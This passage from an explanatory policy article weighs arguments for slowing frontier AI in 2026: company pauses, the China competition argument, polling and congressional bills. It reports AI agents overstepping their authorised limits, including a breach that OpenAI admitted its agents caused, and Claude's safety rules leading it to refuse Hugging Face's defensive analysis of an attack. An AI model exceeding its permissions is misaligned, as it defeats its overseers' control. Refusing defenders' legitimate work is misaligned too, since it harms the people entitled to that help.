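Antoni and St. Onge write that if the danger is so serious, the companies should stop the next release and give up the revenue and the stock-market valuation, and "then maybe we'll believe them."

OpenAI has done some of this. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after further incidents, it said it would pause other training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Altman had already postponed the stock-market listing.

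Anthropic moved the main training of its next model from November to January. InfoCom reports that the company has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. According to Freedom Bunker, it has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. But Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier the same month. The company waits only 14 days before using new models to work on future ones, although Amodei wants the law to require at least 60.

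These sacrifices are real because not all competitors made them. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, a company that expected no catastrophe might also shelve a model that exceeds its authority, because customers would sue. OpenAI's decision is therefore strong evidence that it found a serious fault in one model, but much weaker evidence that its managers expect a catastrophe. Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to a faulty product, since Amodei says no safety incident prompted it, but the rise in the company's share price makes the delay look less costly.

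Some of these doubts don't apply to warnings from people outside the companies. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. He probably gave up a lot of money, which is good evidence that he is sincere. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". He based this on what the companies say about the danger, so his warning adds less independent evidence than it appears to.

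Most people in the debate have a stake in it. Irreplaceable, a campaign group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, needs public concern to attract supporters. Even METR might get more work under Amodei's plan, because he names it as an example of the evaluators he has in mind. METR's report on the breach is still more persuasive than any of the general warnings, because it describes particular events and because OpenAI, which had strong reason to dispute it, has admitted that its agents were responsible.

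### The threat of losing to China

Opponents of a slowdown also make a frightening warning, that rivals would take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". Trump has used the same argument to call for lighter rules. Amodei also uses it to reject a full pause, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

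Under the proposed mechanism, Chinese companies would keep working while American ones waited, catch up, and give Beijing a lasting military or economic advantage. They could plausibly catch up, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. But no country has ever gained that kind of lasting advantage through AI, so it is a speculative risk, like a runaway AI.

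Catching up is also easier than taking the lead, and thezvi doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further by themselves. Slower American progress would slow them too if they depend heavily on distilling American models. Amodei's demand for tighter controls implies that they depend on it to some extent.

Johnson's version of the warning is vague. He doesn't say how large the edge is, how much of it a given delay would use up or what would happen next, so opponents could use his argument against any safety rule, however short the delay. Amodei's figures make it possible to compare proposals. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the American lead. If every 90-day waiting period delayed progress by the full 90 days, two would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a 12-month one. The loss should be smaller in practice, because companies could continue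 research with their older models during the wait. An audit that runs alongside other work might cause almost no delay. The China argument is therefore a strong objection to a long pause that only the United States observes, but a weak one to most of the milder proposals.

The speakers have interests here too. AP reports that Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market, and Anthropic would benefit if the government kept Chinese competitors weak. American chip policy has also been hard to reconcile with the warning. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200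 shipments. A government that feared Chinese parity above everything else would probably not have approved these sales, though officials might answer that they keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers.

The United States controls part of the danger it is warning about. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to stop Chinese developers from remotely using data centres outside China. He argues that a longer American lead would allow companies to be more careful. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a first step towards an agreement to slow down together, though it falls far short of one.

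The argument also holds only if whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it. If an American company lost control of a dangerous system, its lead over China would not protect anyone.

Antoni and St. Onge raise a more practical problem with restrictions. They report that Claude's safety rules led it to refuse when Hugging Face tried to use it to analyse the attack, and the defenders turned to a Chinese model. If so, badly designed safeguards can hurt the people they are meant to protect. The obvious remedy is to give trusted defenders wider access, which would not require dropping the audits.

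### What voters want and what Congress can pass

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". An exit poll in November found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

These figures show that people are concerned, but not that they support a particular trade-off. People who voted against a data centre may have been worried about electricity bills, and those who think AI is moving too fast may have been thinking about jobs. Neither question covered what people would give up for a slowdown. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept later medical advances, or a smaller lead over China, in return for a pause of a stated length.

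Congress had passed none of the main safety bills by early December 2026. In September, some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The recess was due to begin that week, and neither party had agreed on what the safeguards should be. Passing safeguards under those conditions would have left lawmakers very little time to examine them.

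Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want companies to keep a working "kill switch" for their models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

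Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house. With every member voting, that would require at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

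Restrictions on chip exports to China have the best chance of passing sooner. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding them to the annual defence bill.
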